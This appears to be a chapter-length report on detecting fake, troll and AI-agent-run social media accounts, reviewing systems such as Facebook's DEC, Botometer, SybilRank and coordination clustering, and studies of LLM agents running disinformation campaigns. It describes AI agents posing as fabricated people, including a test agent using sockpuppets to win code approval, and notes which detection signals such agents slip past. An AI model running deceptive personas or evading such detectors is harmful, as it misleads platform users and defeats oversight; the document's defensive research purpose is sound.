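The Tor alert that exposed AISI's agent was useful because a test system has few innocent reasons to use an anonymity network, whereas users of a public platform have many. A dissident may need Tor to reach a site the government blocks, or to avoid arrest for what they post there. Other people use privacy tools because they dislike being tracked, and some of those tools hide or alter the browser details that a fingerprint depends on.

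Suppose that 500 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are fake, and that 20 per cent of the fake accounts but only 2 per cent of the honest ones connect through an anonymity network. If the platform flagged all such traffic, it would catch 100 fakes and 190 honest people. Almost two-thirds of the flags would be wrong, even though a fake account is ten times as likely as an honest one to use the network. The rule would also miss the other 400 fakes, including any agent that connects from an ordinary home. Anonymous traffic can justify a closer look at an account that is suspicious for other reasons, but a platform that blocks people for it alone will mostly hurt those who need the network's protection.

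### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

An operator can change most of the evidence described so far. Facebook built Deep Entity Classification (DEC) around the behaviour of everyone and everything connected to an account, which the operator cannot easily change. Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, give the fullest public description of DEC.

DEC runs when an account does something on the site. It checks new accounts often, then less often the longer they stay active. At each check it follows the account's links to other users, groups, photos, posts, devices and IP addresses, then usually goes one step further, for example to friends of friends. To limit the work, it samples at most 50 connected items for each measurement.

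DEC then turns the data it has gathered into statistics. The age of an account is a *direct feature*. The average age of its friends is a *deep feature*, as is the number of accounts that have logged in from the same phone. An operator can control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. DEC calculates more than 20,000 deep features and ignores the suspect account's own direct features, because in an earlier experiment a spam detector that was given data on whether a user had posted a link came to rely on it and flagged almost everyone who had.

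Training takes two stages because reliable labels are scarce. Facebook first trains a neural network on a huge set of rough labels from user reports, simple rules and known attacks. The set described in the paper included about 30 million accounts labelled as fake and smaller groups labelled as hacked, spamming or scamming. When reviewers checked a sample of the rough labels, 90 to 95 per cent were right. The network learns to compress the thousands of features into a few dozen numbers. Facebook then trains a second, smaller model on those numbers and on human reviewers' individual judgements of 240,000 accounts. This model gives each account a score, and Facebook acts on accounts that score too high. Their owners can complete a further check or ask for a human review.

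Xu and colleagues tested DEC on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of flags were correct, it caught half of the abusive accounts. A version without the second stage caught 22 per cent, and a conventional model that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach 95 per cent precision. Half of the accounts in this test were abusive, a far higher share than on the real site, which makes high precision easier to achieve. The check on live data is therefore more convincing. Over a month, reviewers agreed with at least 97 per cent of DEC's decisions.

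During that period, abusive accounts made up an estimated 3.8 per cent of active accounts. Xu and colleagues calculated that DEC had reduced the share by 27 per cent, from 5.2 per cent (VentureBeat had reported a 20 per cent reduction in 2019). They also saw no sign of attackers adapting to DEC, whereas attackers had got round some earlier systems within hours.

These results predate agents that could run accounts, and no comparable public evaluation seems to have followed. DEC's central idea should still work against an agent that runs hundreds of accounts, since the agent cannot control what real users do either. But DEC also relied on it being hard to get many real people to accept a fake account as a friend, and an agent that can hold a convincing conversation with each of them makes that easier.

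The bigger gap is that DEC has little data on accounts with few connections. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such accounts do less harm anyway. That argument is reasonable for spam, which needs an audience, but much weaker for an account like miraholt31, which needed to convince only one maintainer.

### What removal figures leave out

Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, according to Meta (2026). A trade body used Meta's data to compile a total of 3.5 billion for the year, PPC Land reports. These numbers count the accounts Facebook caught, so they rise when detection improves, but also when somebody runs a crude script that opens millions of accounts and loses them within minutes. They exclude attempts that Facebook blocks at sign-up, so a better sign-up filter can make the total fall. Meta's definition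 of a fake account also includes some harmless accounts, such as a personal profile for a pet.

Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026) states that the company found 99.9 per cent of the accounts it removed in the fourth quarter before anyone reported them. This figure covers only accounts that Meta acted on and excludes fakes that nobody noticed, so it does not measure recall.

To learn how many fake accounts remain, a platform has to examine a random sample of all its accounts. In the DEC study, Facebook's reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users a day. Meta estimates that fakes rose from about 4 per cent of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 to 5 per cent in the fourth, even as removals increased by more than half. Xu and colleagues cited 1.3 billion removals in the last quarter of 2020 and an estimate that 5 per cent of monthly users were abusive accounts, about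 the same percentage Facebook had given in 2019. Meta has changed which users it counts, so the estimates are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that billions of removals have made fakes rarer.

The estimates also depend on reviewers, who will count an account as genuine if the fabricated person convinces them. None of the published figures separates agent-run accounts from the rest. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is starting to use AI to help measure how much content breaks its rules. If it does the same for fake accounts, a change in the estimate could come from the new method rather than a change in the number of fakes.

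## Judging one account by its profile and activity

Researchers outside a platform cannot see an account's IP addresses, devices or mouse movements, so most of their published detectors rely on public information, such as the account's profile, its posts, when it posts, and the accounts it follows or replies to.

### From labelled accounts to a score

The best-known detector of this kind is Indiana University's Botometer, which scored Twitter accounts. Its developers began with accounts that people had already labelled as bots or humans. *BotOrNot* (2016), which describes the tool under its original name, reports that this first set contained about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people. The developers converted each account into numbers, called features, covering its profile, its contacts, how its posts spread, and their timing, wording and emotional tone. A later version used more than 1,000 features.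 *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) quotes some of the developers' examples, including username length, account age, whether the account still has the default picture, and how many verbs its tweets contain.

A learning program then looks for combinations of features that separate the two groups. Botometer used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort accounts through a series of yes-or-no questions and then vote. *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign* (2018) explains that Botometer judged a new account by retrieving 300 recent tweets and the public profile data, calculating the same features and returning a score.

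The score measures how closely an account resembles the labelled bots, and the user has to choose the cutoff above which an account counts as a bot. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) applied Botometer to 96,836 accounts that had endorsed false claims about cancer. The tool's scale runs from 1 (probably human) to 5 (probably a bot). Earlier researchers had set the cutoff anywhere from 2.5 to 4, so this study repeated its analysis at every tenth of a point in between. A third of the accounts received no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed.

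Botometer also reproduces any mistakes in the labels it was trained on, and *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) considers many of those labels questionable. Even with perfect labels, it could only learn what past bots looked like. A fake account with a portrait, a plausible username and a well-written biography lacks several of the traits that used to give bots away.

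### Activity as a string of symbols

Another approach records an account's actions in order and ignores most of these details. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) introduced *digital DNA*, which represents an account's history as a string in which each letter stands for one action. The original method compared strings from many accounts to find the longest run of letters they shared. Spambots that follow the same script share long runs, which is rare among unrelated people.

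The string can also reveal something about a single account. Suppose that T stands for an original post, r for a repost and p for a reply, and that two invented accounts have each taken 24 actions:

| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| A | TrrTrrTrrTrrTrrTrrTrrTrr |
| B | pTrrpprTprrTTprpprTrpTpr |

A compression program, like the one that makes a zip file, can store A's history as "Trr" and an instruction to copy it seven more times. B's history has no such pattern, so the program must store most of it letter by letter. The compressed size therefore measures how repetitive the account is. It doesn't show why, since a person who only reposts would produce a row of r's, which compresses even better than A's history.

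*BLOC* (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization) adds symbols for long pauses and uses a second string to record whether each post contains text, links, hashtags, images or mentions. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) describes a version that cuts these strings into two-letter "words" and represents each account by how well each word describes it.

In March 2026, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, used BLOC to measure how much an account's habits change. In the version that worked best for finding bots, they cut each string into segments of four actions and compared every segment with the whole history before it. Their measure, the normalised compression distance, is

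NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed size of a string and xy is the two strings joined together. Suppose that x compresses to 20 bytes and y to 24. If they have a lot in common, the joined string might need only 27 bytes, and the distance is (27 − 20) / 24, or 0.29. If they have little in common, it might need 42, and the distance is 0.92. The researchers counted how many of an account's distances fell into each of ten ranges, separately for actions and content. A classifier then compared the resulting 20 numbers with those of labelled accounts.

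Ariyarathne and colleagues tested this on real Twitter accounts, 32,056 run by bots and 42,773 by people, from datasets that mostly predate language-model bots. People tended to change their habits moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because an operator had given them a new purpose. The classifier reached an F1 score of 86 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for Botometer, which uses 50 times as many features. Repetition doesn't prove deception, though. Ariyarathne and colleagues' own example of a repetitive account is Fox News, which automates its posts but doesn't hide who it is.

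### What a troll's actions imply about its incentives

Repetition is less useful for detecting troll-farm accounts, because employees type the posts themselves. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first tried sorting Twitter accounts into five groups by the mix of actions they took. Russian trolls made up between 5 and 17 per cent of every group, so the sorting did not isolate them.

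Luceri and colleagues then looked at how accounts responded to other people. In reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and estimates what rewards would explain them. They distinguished three situations, depending on whether other users had just reposted the account, had replied to or mentioned it, or had not reacted. In each situation, the account could post something new, repost, reply or do nothing. For each account, the method estimated a reward for each of the 12 pairs of situation and action. One of these numbers is an estimate of how strongly the account is drawn to posting something new after somebody reposts it. A conventional classifier then used the 12 numbers to separate trolls from ordinary users.

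The researchers identified trolls from a list of Internet Research Agency accounts that the US Congress had published. After removing accounts with little activity, they had 342 trolls and 1,981 other users who had discussed the 2016 election. The classifier would score a random troll above a random user 89 per cent of the time. It caught 79.5 per cent of the trolls and wrongly flagged 16.8 per cent of the users. Luceri and colleagues call this conservative, but on a platform where 5 per cent of accounts were trolls, about four-fifths of its flags would be wrong.

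The inferred rewards were more informative than the score. Trolls kept posting original content whether or not anyone responded, while ordinary users seemed to care more about being reposted. The method cannot establish what the employees running the troll accounts wanted, because a daily quota of posts would produce much the same pattern.

Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, applied the idea to Reddit, using 99 accounts that the company had linked to the same Russian agency. Their best classifier reached an F1 score of 94.9 per cent using only patterns of action, compared with 91.2 per cent for one that used the text of the posts. Most of the trolls started new discussions or commented directly on the opening post, and they seldom joined longer exchanges. The classifier consistently missed three accounts that spent most of their time replying to people. These accounts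 also posted no obvious propaganda, so Reddit may have mislabelled them, or the operators may have kept them as cover.

### Accounts that use language models

Those trolls were all people. In an early study of language models, which the University of Washington announced in August 2024, Shangbin Feng and colleagues tested whether the models could help bots escape existing detectors. The models reduced the detectors' performance by up to 30 per cent. Detectors that the team built by training language models for the task lost only 2.3 per cent. The researchers made scripted changes to stored Twitter data from 2022, and no agent ran an account.

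Real agent-run accounts are harder to obtain. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts, the "fox8" botnet, that apparently used ChatGPT to write their posts. A simple script may have decided when to post and whom to follow, so the accounts may not have been run by agents. The set also contains only accounts with signs that investigators could notice.

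Ariyarathne and colleagues' behaviour-change method reached an F1 score of 94 per cent on fox8. The bots' sequences of posts, reposts and replies changed about as much as people's did, but the bots switched more often between kinds of content, for example from plain text to links. On 32 real influence campaigns, run by people, software or both, the method's scores averaged 88 per cent and ranged from 71 to 100. In both tests, however, the classifier had been trained on other accounts from the same botnet or campaign, and a defender facing a new operation has no such examples.

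Researchers have mostly had to use simulations to study bots that choose their own actions. For *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) collected a year of posts and comments by 1,907 real users of six Reddit news forums. They added 1,000 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to an offline copy of the forums. Each agent had a persona, a memory and the aim of spreading disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict or US politics. It read the simulated discussions and decided whether to post, comment or keep browsing. The agents never posted on Reddit itself, so the real users could not reply to them.

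Four classifiers that used only numerical profile and activity data correctly identified 71 to 78 per cent of the accounts in BotSim's data. The same four had scored 96 or 97 per cent on a Twitter dataset from 2015. Language models probably don't explain the whole drop, because the four did about as badly (69 to 76 per cent) on a large Twitter dataset from 2022 that was not built around language-model bots. The platform and the quality of the labels also differ between the datasets. The best detector tested on BotSim's data, which also used information about who interacted with whom, reached 90 per cent.

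In April 2026, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, reported much higher scores on both the real fox8 accounts and BotSim's simulated ones. TRACE-Bot combines three kinds of data. A small language model reads the text in the profile, and a second network processes numerical data about the profile, the compressed size of the action string, and the results of two detectors of machine-written text. The researchers also tested each kind of data on its own:

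| Data available to the detector | Accuracy on fox8 (real accounts) | Accuracy on BotSim (simulated agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, actions and posts | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Classifying accounts by their actions alone was barely better than chance against the simulated agents. An older Digital DNA method that relies on compression did no better against them, with an accuracy of 53 per cent on BotSim compared with 82 per cent on fox8. The simulated agents did not follow a fixed script, so their histories had less repetition to detect.

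The near-perfect results from profiles may overstate how well the detectors would work on new fake accounts. The human accounts in the fox8 set came from four older collections, dated 2017 to 2019, whereas the bots came from one network that investigators found in 2023. TRACE-Bot's profile data include each account's creation date, so the detector may partly have learned which collection an account came from. In BotSim, one model wrote all the fake biographies, and a detector that reads them may have learned that model's habits. Neither cue would help detect a recent fake account created by a different model. Wang, Lin and colleagues did not test TRACE-Bot on bots from outside its training datasets.

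### Operators who post less, and agents that post irregularly

Influence operators appear to have already moved away from the behaviour these detectors look for. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, analyses pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Over that period the accounts halved their number of posts and left longer gaps between them. More of the pro-Russia accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. The company found between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts for each country and concluded that operators were not widely using AI agents to create new ones. They were reusing old accounts instead, which makes an account's age a less reliable sign that it is genuine.

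The company publishes only an outline of its method and offers the full report on request. Its models had an average precision of 86 per cent and recall of 83 per cent. The analysis leaves out accounts created to push a single story, and those so well disguised that they never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. The trend may also have arisen because X became better at removing the busiest accounts, in which case the remaining accounts would seem less active even if no operator had changed its behaviour.

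Timing is an uncertain guide to real AI agents too, as two studies of Moltbook, the social platform for agents, show. Both measured how much the gaps between an account's actions vary relative to their average length. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) treats regular posting as a sign of autonomy, because many agents there run on a schedule, and irregular posting as a sign that a person is prompting the agent. By this standard, only 15 per cent of the accounts it could classify looked autonomous, while 55 per cent looked human-prompted. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of 100 of the most active agents acted at irregular intervals. Yet their typical gap was under four minutes, and the busiest agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which is too fast for a person.

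Irregular timing was common in both studies, but the speeds that *Form Without Function* recorded suggest that software can produce it without a person prompting each action, so it can't show that a person is in control. Extreme speed still points to software, but it appears only if the operator lets the software act that fast.

### Crude automation and the operator's goal

Some operators leave obvious signs of automation. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a real marketplace where software can advertise jobs for people. The most active automated account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds and used three different display names. Others repeatedly reused the same template. Platforms should keep checking for these signs, because doing so takes little effort and catches careless operators.

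Round-the-clock activity, evenly spaced posts, repeated sequences of actions and default profile pictures come from crude automation. They don't help the operator achieve anything, so the operator can remove them without giving up any part of the plan. An AI agent that reacts to what it reads may never produce them.

Other patterns follow from the operator's goal. An influence operation needs to reach many people, which may explain why the Russian trolls started so many discussions and carried on when nobody responded. Luceri and colleagues point out that trolls could escape detection by behaving like everybody else, but would then do less of their job. This argument is weaker for AI agents than for human trolls, because agents can make small talk without taking up an employee's time.

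A pattern that follows from one goal can also mislead a detector when an account has a different goal. miraholt31 needed approval for its code rather than an audience, so it kept replying to objections. A classifier trained on Russian trolls would probably have counted these replies as a sign of an ordinary user. The agent's goal showed in its persistence in seeking approval for the code, which none of these methods records.

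### Why five actions are too few

Most features in these systems are averages, shares or patterns, which all require a history of the account's activity. If 180 of an account's last 300 actions are replies, its long-run share of replies is probably between 54 and 66 per cent. If the account has only 5 actions and 3 are replies, the observed share is the same, but the long-run share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, a range that covers most trolls and most honest users.

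Researchers usually exclude accounts with little activity. Luceri and colleagues required at least ten posts and ten reactions from other people. Ariyarathne and colleagues required 20 tweets and at least three segments when they looked for bots. If each segment is four actions long, an account with five actions has only one complete segment.

Schneider and colleagues offer the best evidence that a few actions can be enough to identify a fake account. After only three actions, their simplest classifier reached an F1 score of 91 per cent, because the Russian trolls tended to open several discussions at once while real newcomers usually began by replying. But the classifier had been trained on other accounts from the same campaign, and the test contained as many trolls as ordinary users. It had learned how one organisation's staff typically began, which is little evidence of how an agent with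 another task would begin. Even within this campaign, Digital DNA found only 37 per cent of the trolls after ten actions.

*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) sets a minimum of ten messages per account and argues that accounts with fewer pose only a limited threat. Facebook's researchers made a similar argument about accounts with few connections. The myNetwork case is evidence against both arguments.

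## Finding accounts that work together

Five actions are too few to judge one account by, but they are more informative if a second account has taken the same five. Independent people seldom do the same unusual things, so a defender can look for accounts that behave too similarly. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method that needs no labelled examples of fake accounts.

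### From shared items to clusters

The analyst first guesses how the accounts might be coordinating and picks a trace that would reveal it, such as the links, hashtags or images they post, or when they post. The analyst then represents each account as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every item in the data. If the trace is links, an account has a zero for each link it never posted.

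Popular items are weak evidence because thousands of unconnected people share them. Pacheco and colleagues therefore used a weighting called TF-IDF in some of their tests, which gives rare items more weight. In its usual form, the weight of item i for account a is

w(a, i) = n(a, i) × ln(N / d(i)),

where n(a, i) is how often the account used the item, N is the number of accounts in the pool and d(i) is the number of accounts that used the item. In a pool of 10,000 accounts, a link that 1,000 of them posted has a weight of ln 10 = 2.30. A link that only five posted has a weight of ln 2,000 = 7.60.

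The next step is to compare every pair of accounts by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ w(a, i) w(b, i) / [√Σ w(a, i)² × √Σ w(b, i)²],

where each sum runs over all the items. The result is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions. Suppose that accounts A and B each posted two links, once each:

| | Rare link (5 accounts) | Popular link 1 (1,000 accounts) | Popular link 2 (1,000 accounts) |
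|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.60 | 2.30 | 0 |
| B | 7.60 | 0 | 2.30 |

Only the rare link is in the numerator, so the similarity is 7.60² / (7.60² + 2.30²) = 57.76 / 63.05, or 0.92. If A and B had instead shared a popular link and each posted a different rare one, the similarity would be 5.29 / 63.05, or 0.08. Without the weights, both results would be 0.50.

The analyst then keeps only the strongest connections. In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5 or 1 per cent. Accounts that remain connected, directly or through others, form a cluster. A person needs to inspect each cluster because a percentage cut always keeps some connections, even when no accounts are coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues suggested that future versions shuffle the data at random to measure how much similarity arises by chance.

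All five case studies used Twitter data. In one, six accounts had passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. In another, 315 accounts that posted about the 2019 Hong Kong protests had shared the same pictures far more often than other accounts did. The researchers had bot scores for three of the case studies. In two of these, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human, so a detector that scored each account separately would have missed them.

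### Friendships as evidence

Friendships can also reveal fake accounts. Security researchers use the term *Sybils* for fake identities that one attacker creates in large numbers to gain influence over a system. The attacker can freely connect Sybils to one another, but can connect one to an honest user only if that user accepts. If honest users mostly refuse, the Sybils form a group with few connections to the rest of the network.

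Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built a ranking system called SybilRank on this assumption. Staff first check a few accounts by hand and give the genuine ones a stock of "trust". In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them:

Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u).

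Here Tᵢ(v) is the trust that account v holds after round i, the sum runs over v's friends u, and deg(u) is the number of friends u has. After enough rounds, each account's trust would depend only on how many friends it had, whether or not it was fake. SybilRank therefore stops early, when trust has spread among honest users but little has reached the fake accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and treats the accounts with the lowest results as the most suspicious.

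Cao and colleagues illustrate this with nine accounts and 648 units of trust, all initially held by two genuine users. After four rounds, the five genuine accounts hold a total of 550 units and the four fakes hold 98, and every genuine account ranks above every fake. Once the trust settles, after more than 50 rounds, the ranking no longer separates genuine accounts from fakes.

The researchers also tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, with 11 million users. Judging by samples they inspected, about 90 per cent of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5 per cent of the accounts users reported. Higher up the list the share fell to about 50 per cent and then 10 per cent, because some fakes had made many real friends. Tuenti was a favourable place to test the method because people could join only by invitation, so every fake account began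 with a link to whoever had invited it.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts, or Sybils, that had been banned by Renren, a Chinese social network with open registration. More than 70 per cent had no links to other Sybils. The largest connected group contained 63,541 Sybils, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to honest users. A method that looks for a tightly knit community of fakes would therefore not have found them.

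Renren's users still accepted only 26 per cent of the Sybils' friend requests on average, compared with 79 per cent of requests from genuine users. Some later methods use these responses to find fakes. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which was tested on Facebook data. After only a few friend requests, it could rank a new fake account as more suspicious than a new genuine one more than 90 per cent of the time. *Íntegro* (2017) acknowledges that fakes with many real friends break SybilRank's assumption. Its system predicts which honest users are likely to accept a fake's friend request, then lets less trust flow through their friendships. According to Boshmaf (2016), it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank when Tuenti used it.

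Like Facebook's DEC, all three systems become less reliable if AI agents can talk honest users into accepting them. Friendship data also doesn't help on a site where strangers can comment on each other's work without connecting first.

### Pairs of sockpuppets

In discussion forums, the useful connections between accounts are replies, votes and shared threads. Kumar and colleagues trained one classifier to decide whether a single account was a sockpuppet, and it ranked a random sockpuppet above a random ordinary user 68 per cent of the time. Another classifier, trained to find the partner of a known sockpuppet, ranked the true partner above an ordinary user 91 per cent of the time.

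Two accounts with the same operator had posted together in 6.6 threads on average, compared with 0.3 for random pairs of ordinary users. They had also voted on each other's posts 9.4 times, compared with 0.4. Most of those votes came from the less active account, which suggests that many operators kept a second account partly to support the first. The operators took more care to vary the details that other users could see. The two accounts' display names were 25 per cent more similar than those of random pairs, while their private email addresses were 50 per cent more similar.

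The 91 per cent figure is probably too high for general use, because the classifier was partly detecting the rule used to label the accounts. The labels required two accounts to have posted in the same discussion, from the same internet address and within 15 minutes, at least three times, and the classifier then used shared discussions as evidence. The votes and email addresses are stronger evidence because they were not used in the labelling. The study also leaves out any operator whose accounts never shared an internet address.

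### Campaigns that a language model writes

In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to use language models to reword their messages, but hoped the reworded posts would keep the same hashtags. In October, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) reported a much broader test in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages, posted from March to August 2025, from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers. About a fifth of the messages concerned the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts.

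The researchers then added invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote everything these channels published, which was mostly ordinary commentary with occasional posts pushing a fictional claim. There were 20 kinds of campaign, with 5, 10 or 20 channels each, and the researchers generated each kind three times. They then measured how often five detectors ranked a campaign channel above a real one, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

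| What the detector compared | Campaigns that left the trace it needs | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% | 36–53% |
| Shared links | 100% | No better than chance |
| Posting at the same moments | 95–97% | 42–54% |
| Similar wording | 86–93% | 63–81% |
| Similar meaning | 100% | 87–94% |

The last detector converts each post into a vector representing its meaning, so a Russian post and its English translation get similar vectors. It found every campaign that posted often, including those that mixed the two languages. The campaigns that were harder for it to detect posted less often and made vaguer claims.

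Even when the detector scored 94 per cent, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found only one from the quiet campaign, on average. In the hardest case, where it scored 87 per cent, the top ten usually contained none. To catch eight of that campaign's ten channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6 per cent of the real ones. If all 195 real channels were active, it would wrongly flag about 32, or four-fifths of all the channels it flagged.

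The error rate also varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 29 per cent of open-source intelligence channels and 27 per cent of Iran-aligned ones, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The detector that compared wording had a different bias, flagging 62.5 per cent of the Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official sources naturally resemble each other. Nobody had labelled the real channels, so some may also have been coordinating, and a few of these "errors" could be correct.

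Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where AI agents ran 100 channels modelled on real ones. The meaning-based detector scored only 57 to 61 per cent. The simulated channels all used the same model and reacted to the same news, which made ordinary channels about 40 times as similar to each other as real ones were. Some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's claim in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these as members of the campaign. Both problems could arise on a real platform if more of its honest users let language models write for them.

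*TeleTwin* tests how well detectors work on machine-written text. It provides little evidence about how agents would organise a campaign, because the researchers chose the claims and the posting times.

### Agents that share a goal

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) left those decisions to the agents. They simulated a social network of 50 agents, of which 10 had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's side. In the first version, the campaign agents shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. In the second, they knew their teammates, and in the third, they also met regularly to agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times.

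| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reshares that went to campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not reported |

Even agents that didn't know about each other behaved alike, and most of the difference from ordinary agents came from the shared goal alone. This is encouraging for defenders, since an operator can hide messages between agents but still has to give them a goal. However, the experiment made coordination easy to see, because the campaign's agents had orders to spread one hashtag, had no reason to avoid detection, and made up a fifth of the network. Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but didn't test whether a detector could pick out the campaign's ten accounts.

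Several of the researchers work at USC. The university's announcement, USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), emphasises that such a campaign would be hard to notice because every post differs slightly and the discussion looks genuine. A platform may still be able to detect the campaign, because it can compare all the posts, while a reader sees only a few at a time.

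Comparing overall opinion before and after a campaign is less useful for finding the accounts behind it. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports simulations in which adding 80 agents raised the share of opposing views by 12.5 per cent in a debate on abortion and 33.2 per cent in one on capitalism. It argues that each message looked organic and that the influence showed only in the overall shift. But news also moves opinion on a real platform, and the shift wouldn't show which accounts caused it.

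In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that platforms should continuously scan for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. They call these patterns "imperfect fingerprints". Filippo Menczer, who co-wrote both that article and the 2020 study of coordinated networks, explains in Stuff's *swarms of ai bots can sway people* (2026) that agents can look different from each other and still be detectable through their objectives.

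The evidence for this argument comes from real campaigns that predate AI agents and from simulations such as Orlando and colleagues'. None of these studies tested a detector on a real group of agents with known members, so the claim that the traces will be strong enough to expose real swarms is still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues also predict that attackers will learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements. They describe detection as an arms race in which defenders try to make attacks harder and more expensive.

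They recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, because defenders cannot see how real swarms make decisions. *TeleTwin*'s results suggest placing the simulated swarms among real accounts, at least until simulated users are as varied as real ones.

### Activists and fans

Honest people also share goals, and many coordinate openly. Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group they found on one day contained 404 accounts, all of which had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. Another group consisted of two accounts that had shared a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare group.

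The method had worked correctly in both cases, because the accounts were acting together. Fans of a pop group would also trigger it if they agreed to post the same hashtag and a link to the new video at eight in the evening. Their posts would match on timing, hashtags and links, and many of them would have joined the platform just to follow the group. Even a news site's share button can produce hundreds of identical messages from people who have never met.

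Weighting rare items more heavily doesn't prevent real activists from being flagged, since a small campaign's hashtag is rare by definition. Stricter thresholds remove chance matches but still flag the most disciplined activists. Similarity alone also can't show the deception that would make coordination inauthentic. Before acting on a cluster, an investigator needs evidence of that deception, such as shared devices behind supposedly unrelated people, or one account that claims to be different people over time.

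### How Meta found an Iranian network

In March 2026 Meta disclosed that it had removed about 300 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages used in an influence operation, according to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026). The operation's fabricated people included a political scientist, a women's rights activist and a satirical cartoonist, each with a detailed backstory and several AI-generated photos. They befriended American users before introducing political messages, while a second layer of accounts amplified their posts.

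The operation started on X in 2024 and reached Meta's platforms in the summer of 2025. Meta said it detected the network late that year through coordinated behaviour across the accounts and links to Iranian operations it already knew about. It didn't say which behaviour or which links. About 41,000 accounts followed the Instagram personas, but real users hardly engaged with them.

Meta connected the accounts even though they mixed political and ordinary content, which made each one look more legitimate. It is unclear how far this applies to AI agents, because the report mentions AI only in connection with the photos. Meta could link the accounts to earlier operations because Iran had done this before, but an agent that invents people for a single task may have no earlier campaign to link to.

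### Why two accounts are too few

Coordination is hardest to tell from coincidence in the smallest groups. Suppose that 1 per cent of the people who comment on code proposals use accounts less than a week old. If two people comment independently on a proposal, the chance that both accounts are new is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Among a million proposals with two commenters each, about 100 would have two new accounts by chance.

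Suppose also that five of the million proposals have a pair of new sockpuppets. A rule that flagged every pair of new accounts would catch all five, but it would also flag the 100 innocent pairs, so only one flag in 21 would be right. The real figure could be worse, because newcomers don't always arrive independently. A teacher may send a whole class to the same project, or an engineer may ask a new colleague to look at a proposal.

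A platform can narrow the rule by also requiring that one account endorses the other within minutes, as happened in AISI's test. If one innocent pair in 20 does that, only five innocent pairs remain, and half the flags are right. But the platform has to choose such conditions in advance, because an investigator who starts with one suspicious pair and searches for oddities will nearly always find some.

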